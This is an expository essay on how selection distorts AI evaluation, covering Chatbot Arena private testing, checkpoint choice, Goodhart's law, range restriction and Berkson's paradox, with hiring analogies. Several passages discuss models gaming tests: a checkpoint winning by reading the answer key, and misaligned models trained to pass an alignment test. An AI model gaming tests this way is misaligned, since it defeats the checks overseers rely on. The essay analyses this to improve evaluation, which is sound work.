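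A test's reliability depends on which models it is used to compare. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the last 30 checkpoints of one small model's training run had scores spread over 1.7 points on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. They treat this variation as noise. A test that easily separates models trained on different data may be nearly useless for separating neighboring checkpoints from one run.

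For each benchmark, Heineman and colleagues divided the spread in scores between models by how much scores fluctuated at the end of training. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a ranking of small models held up for larger ones. Neither the spread nor the fluctuation alone was much use for predicting this. Averaging the results of several checkpoints also improved the predictions, because it reduced the effect of chance fluctuations.

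### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can deliberately take advantage of luck by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers were privately testing multiple variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking site now called Arena. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate ranking for images. Developers could withdraw variants without their scores being published. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

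Singh and colleagues entered one Cohere model twice under different names to see how much luck alone could change its score. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from picking the best of many variants, but they give it as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

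LMArena's operators disputed much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they said that the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and that the identical models' scores lay within each other's margins of error. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it would fade as new votes arrived. They added that any developer could test variants and that the rules had been public since March 2024. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation confuses luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a developer find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job.

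The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed by an earlier reply from the operators. He thought it skipped the most interesting point, which is that a company could try dozens of models and publish only the winner's score.

The two estimates of luck are broadly consistent once you account for the number of votes. The identical models had margins of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11, so a gap of 17 points between two copies is not unusual. The best of 27 such copies would gain about 22 points by luck (2.0 × 11). LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, which takes roughly five times as many votes. Private testing can therefore inflate a new score based on few votes, and the inflation shrinks as votes accumulate. The operators are right about the long run, but a launch-day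 ranking may have most of its influence in the first week.

The operators consider it legitimate to pick among truly different variants, but doing so changes the model that users get, whereas picking among identical copies does not. Picking the best of 27 variants has a selection intensity of about 2.0, and any unmeasured trait that correlates with votes shifts accordingly. Fresh votes later correct the score, but by then the developer has already released that variant.

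The site has since done more to tighten its labels than its limits on private testing. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, as updated in May 2025, introduced a "provisional" mark for models whose developers had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The mark stayed until the model received 2,000 fresh votes. By April 2026 the threshold of ten was gone. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the mark, now called "preliminary", to the score of any model tested anonymously before its release. The later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps that rule. It still lets developers test several private variants and withdraw them, and it states no maximum. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict cap, suggesting three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every score.

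Collecting more votes can't reveal traits that voters don't notice. Arena's Alignment Index, introduced in October, is better suited to finding them because it checks for unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### Choosing a checkpoint in fine-tuning

Within a single training run, luck can account for nearly all of the top-scoring checkpoint's apparent advantage. Chang and colleagues found that choosing checkpoints by accuracy barely beat keeping the last one. They also split the test questions of 75 runs in half, picked each run's most accurate checkpoint on one half, and scored it on both. The chosen checkpoint beat the run's last one by 1.33 points on the half used for choosing, but by only 0.05 points on the other half, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to +0.34.

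Larger validation sets helped. Checkpoints chosen with about 310 questions instead of 32 were 0.32 points more accurate on fresh mathematics questions. In a repeat with 12 new runs on commonsense questions, going from 32 to 1,024 questions added 0.87 points. Even then, the chosen checkpoints beat the last ones by only 0.09 points, well within the margin of error. This is probably because the last checkpoint was already better than the average of its run, so careful selection gave about the same accuracy as using the last checkpoint.

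Results are similar when developers train a model by rewarding good answers, a method called reinforcement learning. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained three small models this way and saved ten checkpoints per run. For models trained on school mathematics, they compared selection methods on four harder mathematics tests. The checkpoint with the highest reward on validation questions beat the last checkpoint in six of the 12 comparisons and lost in the other six.

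Nguyen and colleagues propose choosing the checkpoint by its rewards on the questions where the model was least certain. This beat using the last checkpoint in eight of 12 comparisons, but that isn't much evidence that the method works better, because each figure averages only three runs and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

None of these experiments measured honesty or any other character trait, and the tiny gains in accuracy don't show that such traits stay the same. When luck decides between checkpoints, the developer is in effect picking one at random, and it may come from early in the run. If honesty drifts during training, an early checkpoint can be noticeably more or less honest than the last one at the same accuracy.

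### Extremes, curves and heavy tails

Even when the relationship between score and a trait is linear, people tend to expect too much of it at the extremes. If score and honesty have a correlation of 0.3, the top scorer among 20 checkpoints is also the most honest only about one time in eight, compared with one in 20 if the two are unrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, the top scorer's honesty averages 1.68 standard deviations above the pool average, compared with 1.87 for the most honest checkpoint. In a bell-shaped pool with any correlation below 1, the chance that one candidate leads on both shrinks toward zero as the pool grows. A developer who wants the most honest model therefore can't rely on picking the top scorer, even when the correlation is high.

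The straight line itself may be wrong. Suppose that honesty is highest among checkpoints with middling accuracy and falls off toward both ends. With $z$ for a checkpoint's accuracy in standard deviations from the average, let its expected honesty be

$$-0.2\,(z^2-1)$$

standard deviations from the pool's average. The correlation between accuracy and honesty across such a pool is exactly zero. Yet the best of 20 has an average $z^2$ of about 3.76, so its expected honesty is 0.55 standard deviations below average, practically the same loss as from a correlation of −0.3. The rule that selection harms only negatively correlated traits thus depends on the straight line. A correlation mostly describes the many candidates near the middle, and the developer picks from the edge. It is worth plotting the two measures against each other and looking at the top few candidates separately.

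Another danger is that rare, enormous errors can make a stricter threshold select less skilled candidates. Suppose scores measure skill exactly, except that one candidate in 1,000 has found the answer key and gains 10 standard deviations, whatever its skill. If a developer accepts every candidate scoring at least 2 standard deviations above average, the accepted candidates' skill averages 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. At a threshold of 3, that average falls to 1.9, because over 40% of the accepted candidates have the answer key. At a threshold of 4, nearly all of them have it, and average skill drops to 0.13, barely better than a random pick.

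Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the measured score as $U=V+X$, true value plus error, and ask what happens to the average of $V$ among candidates whose score exceeds a threshold $t$ as $t$ rises. The answer depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. If the error has a heavy tail, with extremes rarer than moderate values but not exponentially so, and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, then

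$$\lim_{t\to\infty}E[V\mid X+V\ge t]=E[V].$$

The selected candidates are then no better than the pool, because an enormous score is more likely to come from one freak error than from extraordinary quality. But if the error has a light tail, as a bell curve does, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates keeps growing. Both results assume that error and true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

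They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The grades mostly followed something like a bell curve, both on random text and on text written by another language model, though one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those two graders, but later ones, or graders of long tasks with many ways to cheat, may not behave as well.

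This matters more when there are more candidates. If one candidate in 1,000 has the answer key, a pool of 20 has about a 2% chance of including one, and a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance. If an unmeasured trait had nothing to do with the error, the winner's expected level of that trait would return to the pool average, as its expected skill would. But a checkpoint that wins by reading the answer key may well take other shortcuts. With heavy-tailed error, picking the top score could then select a model that is much less honest than the pool average and no more skilled.

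### When each winner seeds the next pool

Animal breeders select repeatedly, and their basic rule is the breeder's equation,

$$\Delta=h^2 D.$$

Here $D$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation, $\Delta$ is the improvement in the next generation, and $h^2$, the heritability, is the share of the variation that parents pass on. If a third of the variation in egg-laying is heritable, hens that lay 30 more eggs a year than average will have daughters that lay about 10 more, provided the breeder selects the cocks just as strictly.

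A developer who fine-tunes the winning checkpoint to produce the next pool is doing something close to this. For the score, reliability plays the part of heritability, because skill carries over to the next round and luck doesn't. Unmeasured traits also carry over, since the next run starts from an exact copy of the winner. If a fraction $b$ of the shift survives further training, and each new pool has the same spread and correlation as the last, the total expected shift after $g$ rounds is

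$$g\,b\,i\,r\,s_H.$$

With 20 checkpoints per round, a standard deviation of 4 points in honesty and full inheritance, even a correlation of −0.1 between honesty and benchmark score lowers honesty by 0.75 points per round, or 3.7 points after five rounds. At −0.3, the five-round loss is 11.2 points, enough to lower a model's honest answers from 85% to about 74%.

Chance differences also accumulate over successive rounds, because each winner's honesty differs at random from its pool's average by about 4 points and the next pool inherits that difference. After five rounds, the random part has a standard deviation of about $4\sqrt{5}\approx 9$ points. Even if score and honesty were uncorrelated, about one such series in six would end up at least 9 points less honest than it began, and about as many would end up at least 9 points more honest. Geneticists call this drift. Breeders limit it by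 keeping many parents in each generation, which averages out their random differences, but a developer usually keeps one checkpoint.

Neither the trend nor the drift has to continue at the same pace. The formula holds only if further training keeps producing new variation in honesty and leaves the correlation between honesty and the score unchanged. Either condition may fail after a few rounds. A new base model trained from scratch inherits from its predecessors only whatever it picks up from text they wrote.

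## How selection changes the correlations among the selected

People studying how a score relates to another trait usually have data only on selected candidates. An employer has performance ratings only for the people it hired, and the public can test only the models that companies released. Correlations can be much weaker in the selected group than in the full pool, and one common way of selecting can even reverse their sign, so that two traits that are positively correlated in the pool are negatively correlated among the selected candidates.

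### Selecting on one test

Suppose a test and job performance have a correlation of 0.50 among applicants, and an employer hires everyone who scores above average. Among the hires, the correlation is 0.33. Each extra point on the test still adds the same amount to a person's expected performance, but the hires' scores are closer together, so they explain less of the variation in performance. Psychologists call this narrowing of scores "range restriction."

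A short calculation gives the size of the drop, provided that performance rises in a straight line with the score and scatters evenly around it. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of scores among the selected, divided by the standard deviation in the pool. In the pool, scores account for a share $r^2$ of the variance in performance. Selection shrinks that part to $r^2u^2$ and leaves the rest, $1-r^2$, as it was. The correlation among the selected is therefore

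$$r'=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

Cutting a bell curve at its average leaves a standard deviation of 0.60 times the original, and with $r=0.50$ the formula gives 0.33. The same algebra also works backward. With $U=1/u$, the correlation in the pool is

$$r=\frac{U\,r'}{\sqrt{1+(U^2-1)\,r'^2}}.$$

Robert Thorndike published this correction in 1949, and it is still widely used, according to Hunter, Schmidt and Le in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*. Applied to a correlation of 0.33 among the hires, with a $U$ of 1.67, it recovers the original 0.50.

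The drop is larger when an employer is more selective. When the insurance company hires the top ten of 200 applicants, the hires' scores are about 0.37 times as spread out as those of all the applicants. If the test has a validity of 0.30, the expected correlation among the hires is about 0.12. With ten people, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant. The company would therefore almost certainly conclude that its test predicts nothing, and it might drop a useful test.

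People who compare only the leading AI models face the same problem. The six models that Epoch AI tried out on its own staff's work all came from near the top of the field. If a benchmark index has a correlation of 0.9 with quality of work across all released models, and the leaders' scores are a quarter as spread out as everyone's, the correlation among the leaders would be about 0.46. An index can therefore separate good models from bad ones very well even if its relationship with quality is weak among the leaders.

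The formula also applies to unmeasured traits. If accuracy and honesty have a correlation of −0.3 across a pool of models, and a developer keeps the most accurate tenth, the correlation among the models it keeps is about −0.13. Since $r'$ always has the same sign as $r$, selecting on the score alone can hide a trade-off but can't create one.

### The dispute over correcting hiring data

Thorndike's formula requires knowing how widely scores varied among the applicants. Most studies of hiring tests don't record this, because the researchers gave the test to people who already had the job. Psychologists have argued for decades about what to assume instead, and their estimates of how useful ability tests are depend largely on that assumption.

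Schmidt and Hunter's estimate of 0.51 for ability tests came from Hunter's earlier analysis of studies of a US government aptitude test. Hunter had data only on employees, so he pooled employees from all the jobs and used the spread of their scores in place of the missing figure for applicants. By this measure, the typical group of employees had scores 0.67 times as spread out as the applicants', which led to a large correction.

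Sackett and colleagues objected in 2022 that the narrowing could hardly have been so severe. If an employer hired people by interview and tested their ability later, hiring narrowed the spread of ability scores only to the extent that interview ratings correlate with ability. Even with a correlation of 0.5 and half the applicants hired, the standard deviation of ability falls only to 0.92 of its original value. For it to fall to 0.67, employers would have had to hire on something nearly identical to the test. In a later set of 264 studies of the same test, the ratio was 0.94.

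The assumed amount of range restriction can affect a corrected correlation more than the data do. Sackett and colleagues describe a British meta-analysis that started from an average observed correlation of 0.22. Correcting for noise in the performance ratings raised it to 0.31, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.48. The second correction used a $U$ of 1.67, derived from studies of applicants and from hiring rates, although an estimated 80 to 85% of the studies had tested current employees. When researchers lack good information about applicants, Sackett and colleagues would rather make no correction and accept an estimate that is slightly too low.

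Other psychologists think the usual corrections are too small. In 2006 Hunter and colleagues argued that earlier meta-analyses had underestimated the validity of ability tests by about 25%. When an employer hires on something other than the test, the range of real ability narrows among the people hired, but the random error in their later test scores varies as much as before. The spread of observed scores therefore shrinks less than the spread of real ability, and Thorndike's formula corrects too little.

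In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) add that restriction may have occurred even when a study gives no information about it. They report that employees' scores are typically about 0.70 times as spread out as applicants' on ability tests and about 0.90 times on personality tests. Thorndike's formula corrects a validity of 0.31 to 0.42 with the first ratio and to 0.34 with the second. For studies without applicant data, they recommend using national norms and reducing the spread somewhat, since people who apply for the same job differ less than the whole workforce. However, in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) identify using national norms in place of recent local applicant pools as a source of overcorrection.

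The critics also point out that observed validities are about the same for applicants and current employees, which suggests similar restriction in both. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in some of the applicant studies of the government test, the employers never saw the scores and couldn't have hired on them. The restriction was therefore indirect there too. But *It takes more than meta analysis to kill cognitive ability* reasonably argues that ability tests are so common in hiring that many of the employees in these studies may have got their jobs partly through one.

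Part of the disagreement is about what counts as performance. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) argue that the validity of ability tests is still close to 0.51 when researchers measure performance objectively instead of asking supervisors. In the US Army's Project A, ability correlated 0.47 with general soldiering proficiency before any correction for range restriction. But the proficiency measure included written job-knowledge tests, which partly test the same ability, and Sackett's team regards hands-on tests as measures of maximum performance.

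The dispute continues. Sackett's team maintained in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* that restriction is often negligible in studies of current employees. Several of the team's critics later co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025). For supervisors' ratings, 0.31 is probably somewhat too low because it isn't corrected for any restriction that occurred. The older figure of 0.51 depends on a degree of restriction that later studies of the same test didn't find.

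An AI developer can avoid this argument by keeping the scores of every checkpoint it considered, including rejected ones, and calculating $u$ from them. Outsiders who see only released models are in the psychologists' position.

### Selecting on a sum

Employers and universities often add several scores together, so strength on one can offset weakness on another. Selecting on this composite affects correlations far more than applying a cutoff to one test. In *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) simulated 1,000 applicants whose scores on two tests, A and B, correlated at 0.50. They then selected half of the applicants, using a different rule each time.

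| Rule for keeping half the applicants | Correlation of A and B among those kept |
|---|---|
| Highest on A | 0.33 |
| A minimum on A, then a minimum on B | 0.35 |
| Highest on 10A + B | 0.25 |
| Highest on 3A + B | 0.13 |
| Highest on A + B | 0.05 |

Selecting applicants on the equally weighted sum of the two scores nearly eliminated the correlation between them. When the two tests were unrelated to begin with, the same rule produced a correlation of −0.47. An applicant with a poor score on one test gets in only with an excellent score on the other, so admitted applicants with a low score on one test tend to have a high score on the other.

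If scores A and B each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is $r$, the sum A + B has variance $2(1+r)$ and the difference A − B has variance $2(1-r)$. The correlation is therefore positive when the sum varies more than the difference, so that candidates differ mainly in overall quality, and negative when the difference varies more, so that they differ mainly in which test they are better at.

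If the two scores follow a joint bell curve, the sum and the difference are independent. Choosing on the sum then multiplies the variance of the sum by some factor $k$ below 1 and doesn't affect the difference. The correlation $r'$ among the selected follows from

$$\frac{1+r'}{1-r'}=k\,\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

For $r=0.50$, the variance of the sum is three times that of the difference before selection. Keeping the top half gives $k=0.363$, which reduces the ratio to 1.09 and the correlation to 0.04, almost the same as the simulated result. Keeping the top tenth gives $k=0.169$, which reduces the ratio to 0.51, so the difference now has about twice the variance of the sum, and the correlation is −0.33.

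| Correlation in the pool | Top 50% kept | Top 30% | Top 10% | Top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.71 | −0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

(For a pool correlation of 0.50 and the top 30%, the 2007 article prints −0.148, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

Even a correlation as high as 0.80 disappears among the top 2%. The selected candidates still outscore the pool on both tests. With a correlation of 0.50 in the pool, the top tenth average about 1.5 standard deviations above the pool's average on both A and B. The negative correlation means that, within this top tenth, candidates who score higher on A tend to score lower on B.

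Multiple-hurdle selection instead sets a separate minimum for each test, and a high score on one test does not lower the minimum on another. Sackett and colleagues removed the lowest quarter of applicants on A and then the lowest third of the remaining applicants on B. That also kept half the pool, but the correlation was still 0.35. If two traits are unrelated in the pool, fixed minimums leave them unrelated. If they follow a joint bell curve with a positive correlation, minimums can weaken the correlation but never make it negative.

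A correction therefore has to match the selection rule. Thorndike's formula assumes a cut on one test. If models are chosen on A + B and the correlation between A and B falls to 0.05, the formula raises it only to 0.07. In the formula for sums, dividing by $k$, the fraction of the variance of A + B that remains after selection, recovers the full 0.50. Someone who doesn't know whether an organization added the scores or set minimums can't tell which correction to use.

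In ordinary hiring the effect seems modest. Sackett and colleagues grouped existing studies of the correlation between ability tests and interview ratings by how employers had used the two. The average correlation was 0.19 where employers had used at most one of them to hire, and 0.13 where they had used both or might have. Many employers aren't very selective and also weigh other things, which weakens the effect.

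### Admissions and Berkson's paradox

Robyn Dawes described this reversal in a 1971 study of graduate admissions. As Sackett and colleagues recount, Dawes saw that two qualities can be positively correlated among applicants but negatively correlated among admitted students if the university lets strength in one make up for weakness in the other. Someone who studies only enrolled students might then find that those with the best grades have weaker test scores. The positive correlation is missing from this group because the students with both poor grades and poor test scores are at other universities.

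Applicants to medical and dental schools in Belgium, for example, took tests of science knowledge, cognitive ability and judgment in practical situations, along with a written exercise, and about 30% passed on the combined score. Among the 1,787 students who passed and enrolled, science knowledge and cognitive ability had a correlation of only 0.13, although decades of research had found the two strongly related. Sackett and colleagues had the combined scores used for selection, so they could apply the right correction, which gave an estimate of 0.46 for the full applicant pool. The correction for a cut on a single test would have given only 0.16.

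In the same data, one correlation changed sign when corrected for selection. Among enrolled students, ability had a correlation of −0.07 with grades in science courses, which a careless reader could easily have taken to mean that cleverer students generally do slightly worse. After correction, the correlation was 0.16. The schools couldn't select on these grades, which didn't exist yet, but they did select on science knowledge, which goes with better grades, and students with lower ability had needed more of it to get in.

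This effect is called Berkson's paradox, after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital records in 1946. Suppose diabetes and gallbladder inflammation are unrelated in the population, and either can put a person in the hospital. A patient without diabetes must be there for some other reason, which may be gallbladder inflammation. Gallbladder inflammation is therefore more common among patients without diabetes, which makes diabetes seem protective even though the two conditions are unrelated in the population.

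### Google and the programming contests

The best-known example in the software industry concerns programming contests, in which people race to solve set problems. In a 2015 lecture in Vienna, Peter Norvig said that Google had applied machine learning to its hiring data and was surprised to find that winning such contests was "a negative factor for performing well on the job" (*Berksons paradox*, 2015). According to *Being good at programming competitions* (2015), Norvig suggested that contest winners are used to producing solutions fast, while the job rewards people who slow down and make sure things are right.

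Several writers soon offered a statistical explanation. *Berksons paradox* describes a hypothetical university that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on both contests and job skills and accepts those with a total of at least 150. The two scores are unrelated among applicants, but their correlation among accepted students is about −0.48, even though contests don't affect job skills.

In *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good*, the engineer Erik Bernhardsson argued that Google must have given contests too much weight in hiring. In his simulation, contest skill and job skill had a slight positive correlation among applicants. The correlation among hires stayed positive, at almost 0.2, when the company hired perfectly, but turned negative when it overweighted contests. He added in *How to hire smarter than the market* that competition for staff strengthens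 the effect. People who excel at everything take better offers elsewhere, so an ordinary employer sees neither the best candidates nor the worst.

An employer can't hire on job performance itself, which comes later, so the explanation needs one more step. Let $x$ be contest results, $y$ job performance and $z$ the total score on which the company hires. If hiring multiplies the variance of $z$ by $k$, the correlation of $x$ and $y$ among the hires is

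$$r'_{xy}=\frac{r_{xy}-(1-k)\,r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{\left[1-(1-k)\,r_{xz}^2\right]\left[1-(1-k)\,r_{yz}^2\right]}}.$$

Suppose that job performance has a correlation of 0.2 with contest results and 0.5 with interview scores, and that contest results and interview scores are uncorrelated. If a company weights the two equally and hires the top 5% of applicants, the correlation between contest results and performance among its hires will be about −0.15. This happens because hires with better contest results tend to have lower interview scores, and interview scores predict performance better.

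With the best possible weights, two for the contest to five for the interview, the correlation among the hires is about +0.03. These weights make $r_{xz}\,r_{yz}$ equal to $r_{xy}$, so the top of the fraction becomes $k\,r_{xy}$, which is positive whenever $r_{xy}$ is. In this simple model, a negative correlation among the hires therefore means that the company gave contests too much weight, but it doesn't mean that contests should have counted for nothing.

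Furrow (2017), who led engineering for Google's programming contest, Code Jam, thinks Google did give contest results too much weight in hiring. In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, he writes that Google hired him as an intern after a single phone interview, when he had a physics degree, no experience and a good Code Jam result. He compares hiring this way to filling half a basketball team with the highest jumpers in the country. The jumpers would be the worst players on the team, because the other half would have been chosen for playing well.

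Furrow also doubts that the study found much. As he recalls it, a Google team in the mid-2000s trained a model to predict job performance from many facts about each employee, and the model gave contest participation a negative weight. The winner of a major contest got the same label as someone who had lost an easy regional one. The facts also overlapped, so the weight of each depended on the others. For example, a model that gives a large bonus for a computer science degree could subtract part of it for contests simply because many people have both. Furrow reports, as hearsay, that senior engineers attacked the findings and that the project ended soon afterward.

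Norvig later withdrew the claim. He wrote in an online discussion that the correlation had been real in the first, small set of data but went away when Google gathered more. He concluded that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some accidental correlations and can make up a story about each.

The finding was thus probably due to chance, although it had been explained in two ways, that contest winners work too hastily and that Google had overweighted contests. Berkson's paradox is real, and Google's hiring may well have produced some of it, but it can explain almost any negative correlation in a selected group. Anyone who invokes it should first check that the correlation holds up in new data, and then that the organization did trade one quality off against the other. A correlation of zero among Google's staff doesn't establish that contests are useless for hiring, because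 the correlation among applicants could still be positive.

### What released models can and can't reveal

Released AI models are also a selected group. Suppose a developer has nine checkpoints, one for each combination of capability and safety grades from 1 (low) to 3 (high), so the two traits are uncorrelated. If the developer releases only models whose grades add up to at least 5, three qualify, with capability and safety grades of (3, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 3). Among these three, the correlation between capability and safety is −0.5, even though the release rule didn't change any model. Their average safety grade is 2.67, compared with 2 for all nine checkpoints.

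A larger pool can make the false trade-off look convincing. Suppose developers consider 200 candidates whose capability and safety are unrelated and release the 20 with the highest sums of the two. The expected correlation among the 20 is about −0.71, well beyond the magnitude of 0.44 needed for statistical significance. An analyst might conclude that making a model more capable makes it less safe. Even if the two traits had a correlation of 0.50 in the pool, their expected correlation among the released models would be about −0.33. A developer who mistook this for an effect of training might hold back capability to gain safety, even though the more capable candidates in its pool tend to be safer.

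It is uncertain how closely real releases follow such a rule. A developer is in effect adding usefulness and safety together when it accepts somewhat more risk for a much more useful model, or releases a less capable model because it is unusually safe. The safety tests that can stop a launch at OpenAI are hurdles, which can't turn a positive correlation negative by themselves. Most developers probably set some absolute limits and make a general judgment about everything else. The market adds another filter, since few people buy or study a model that is mediocre in every respect.

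The correlation among released models can mislead a buyer who picks the most capable one. It comes mostly from models near the bar, where weak capability or safety must be offset by strength in the other, and the most capable model is usually far above the bar. In a pool of 200 with a correlation of 0.50, its capability is expected to be about 2.7 standard deviations above average, so it would nearly always qualify for release. By the shift formula, the correlation in the original pool implies an expected safety about 1.4 standard deviations above the pool's average, only slightly below the 1.5 of a typical released model.

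If capability and safety are unrelated in the pool, a buyer who chooses the most capable released model gives up some safety compared with the other released models. Its expected safety is only about 0.3 standard deviations above the pool's average, while released models average 1.2 above it. The most capable model is still, on average, no less safe than a candidate picked at random from the pool.

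To find out whether capability and safety really conflict, a researcher would need scores for the candidates that developers rejected, especially those weak on both, because a rule based on the sum of the two scores removes exactly that group. Near misses alone wouldn't help much, since they show almost the same trade-off as the models just above the cutoff. A random sample of the whole pool would be enough if the developer ran the same tests on every candidate and didn't leave out candidates with embarrassing results.

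The researcher also has to decide which checkpoints belong in the pool. A checkpoint from the first hours of training may be bad at both mathematics and refusing dangerous requests because it has learned very little. Including many of these would create a positive correlation that reflects only the progress of training. A fair comparison uses checkpoints that the developer could seriously have released, from several runs and at a similar stage of training. The scores should come from before the developer repaired any faults in the winner, because repairs change the released model but not the rejected ones.

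Developers who don't want to share rejected checkpoints could still publish the number of candidates, the average and standard deviation of each score, and the correlation between the scores across the whole pool. Outsiders could then see whether the traits were negatively correlated before selection. If the developers also explained how they weighted the scores, outsiders could calculate how much of the correlation among the released models comes from selection.

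## Choosing among finished models compared with training toward the score

Choosing among finished models doesn't change them, so the winner's hidden traits depend on how those traits already correlate with scores in the pool. Training toward the score changes the models and can raise their scores without improving the traits that usually accompany high scores. The same test can therefore be much more useful for rejecting finished models than as a training target.

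### One test, used in two ways

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model. One idea in ten works, and a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the developer discards it and tries another idea. Of 1,000 models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and the developer must train five or six models on average to get one that passes.

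Now suppose the developer rewards the model for passing the test during training, and that the test is easy to get around, so that a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. Training will probably find that change. Nearly every model then passes, and a passing model has about the same 10% chance of being aligned as any other. Bayes' rule, written in odds, covers both cases:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}.$$

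The first fraction on the right is the factor by which the test result multiplies the odds. When the developer uses the test only to reject models, the fraction is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. Training on the test pushes the fraction toward 1.

The 50% follows from the arithmetic, but the 10% is a guess about how training would go. Rewarding a model for passing might also make it more likely to become aligned, especially early on, before its goals have settled. If that raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than by rejecting failures, even though the test had become useless. Rejecting failures may also require more training runs than a developer can afford. With only three runs, there is a 55% chance that no model passes.

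### When the 50% doesn't hold

With less favorable numbers, rejecting models that fail the test helps little. If one idea in 100 produces an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. In the original example, adding a second test with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would raise the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 90%, but it would take about 11 training runs instead of five or six. Tests written by the same people, however, probably miss some of the same problems.

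A more serious objection is that training ideas may succeed or fail together, because they come from the same research community and share many assumptions. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and if the third is the first to pass, it is about 1%. Each failure is evidence that the whole list is bad, so a developer who keeps going until a model passes will usually end up with a misaligned one that passed by chance.

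Developers also don't pick ideas at random. They look at the last score and adjust. Suppose that, after a failure, the developer makes a small change to the same model and tests it again, and that the changes never affect alignment but give the model a fresh chance of passing (90% if it is aligned, 10% if not). The more attempts each model gets, the less a pass is worth:

| Attempts allowed per model | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
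|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 30 | 10% |

After 30 attempts, the developer has not technically trained on the test, but the result is about the same as if it had.

### Faking and coaching in hiring

Employers face the same problem when applicants prepare for a test. Personality questionnaires are especially vulnerable because applicants can see which answer the employer wants to a question like "Do you finish what you start?"

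Suppose a questionnaire measures conscientiousness perfectly when people answer truthfully, but one applicant in five fakes and gains 1.5 standard deviations. If faking is unrelated to conscientiousness and the employer hires the top tenth, about three in four of the hires will be fakers. The hires will still be fairly conscientious, averaging 1.34 standard deviations above the pool, compared with 1.75 if everyone had answered truthfully. Because faking raises scores, the employer selects against honesty without considering it.

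If all the applicants had faked by the same amount, the employer would have hired the same people, because their ranking would not have changed. The harm comes from some applicants faking more than others. The effect of coaching also depends on what the coach teaches. Practice in reasoning might make someone better at the job, while tips about the answer format raise only the score. A developer who trains a model on thousands of problems resembling a benchmark's may be improving its reasoning and also teaching it the format, and the two effects can't be separated using the benchmark score.

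### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the failures it covers into four forms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the score and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so a high score partly reflects something other than the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The winner's curse is another example, as are the misaligned models that pass a 90% accurate test by luck. Choosing from a finished pool always involves this form of the problem, which is the easiest to deal with because a developer can use Bayes' rule to discount the winner's score.

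The extremal form occurs when a search goes beyond the range in which score and goal were related. For example, longer answers may be better up to a page and worse after that. Choosing from a large pool can reach such extremes, just as training can. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply. Heavy-tailed errors can leave the top scorers no better than the pool, or even reverse the relationship between score and goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

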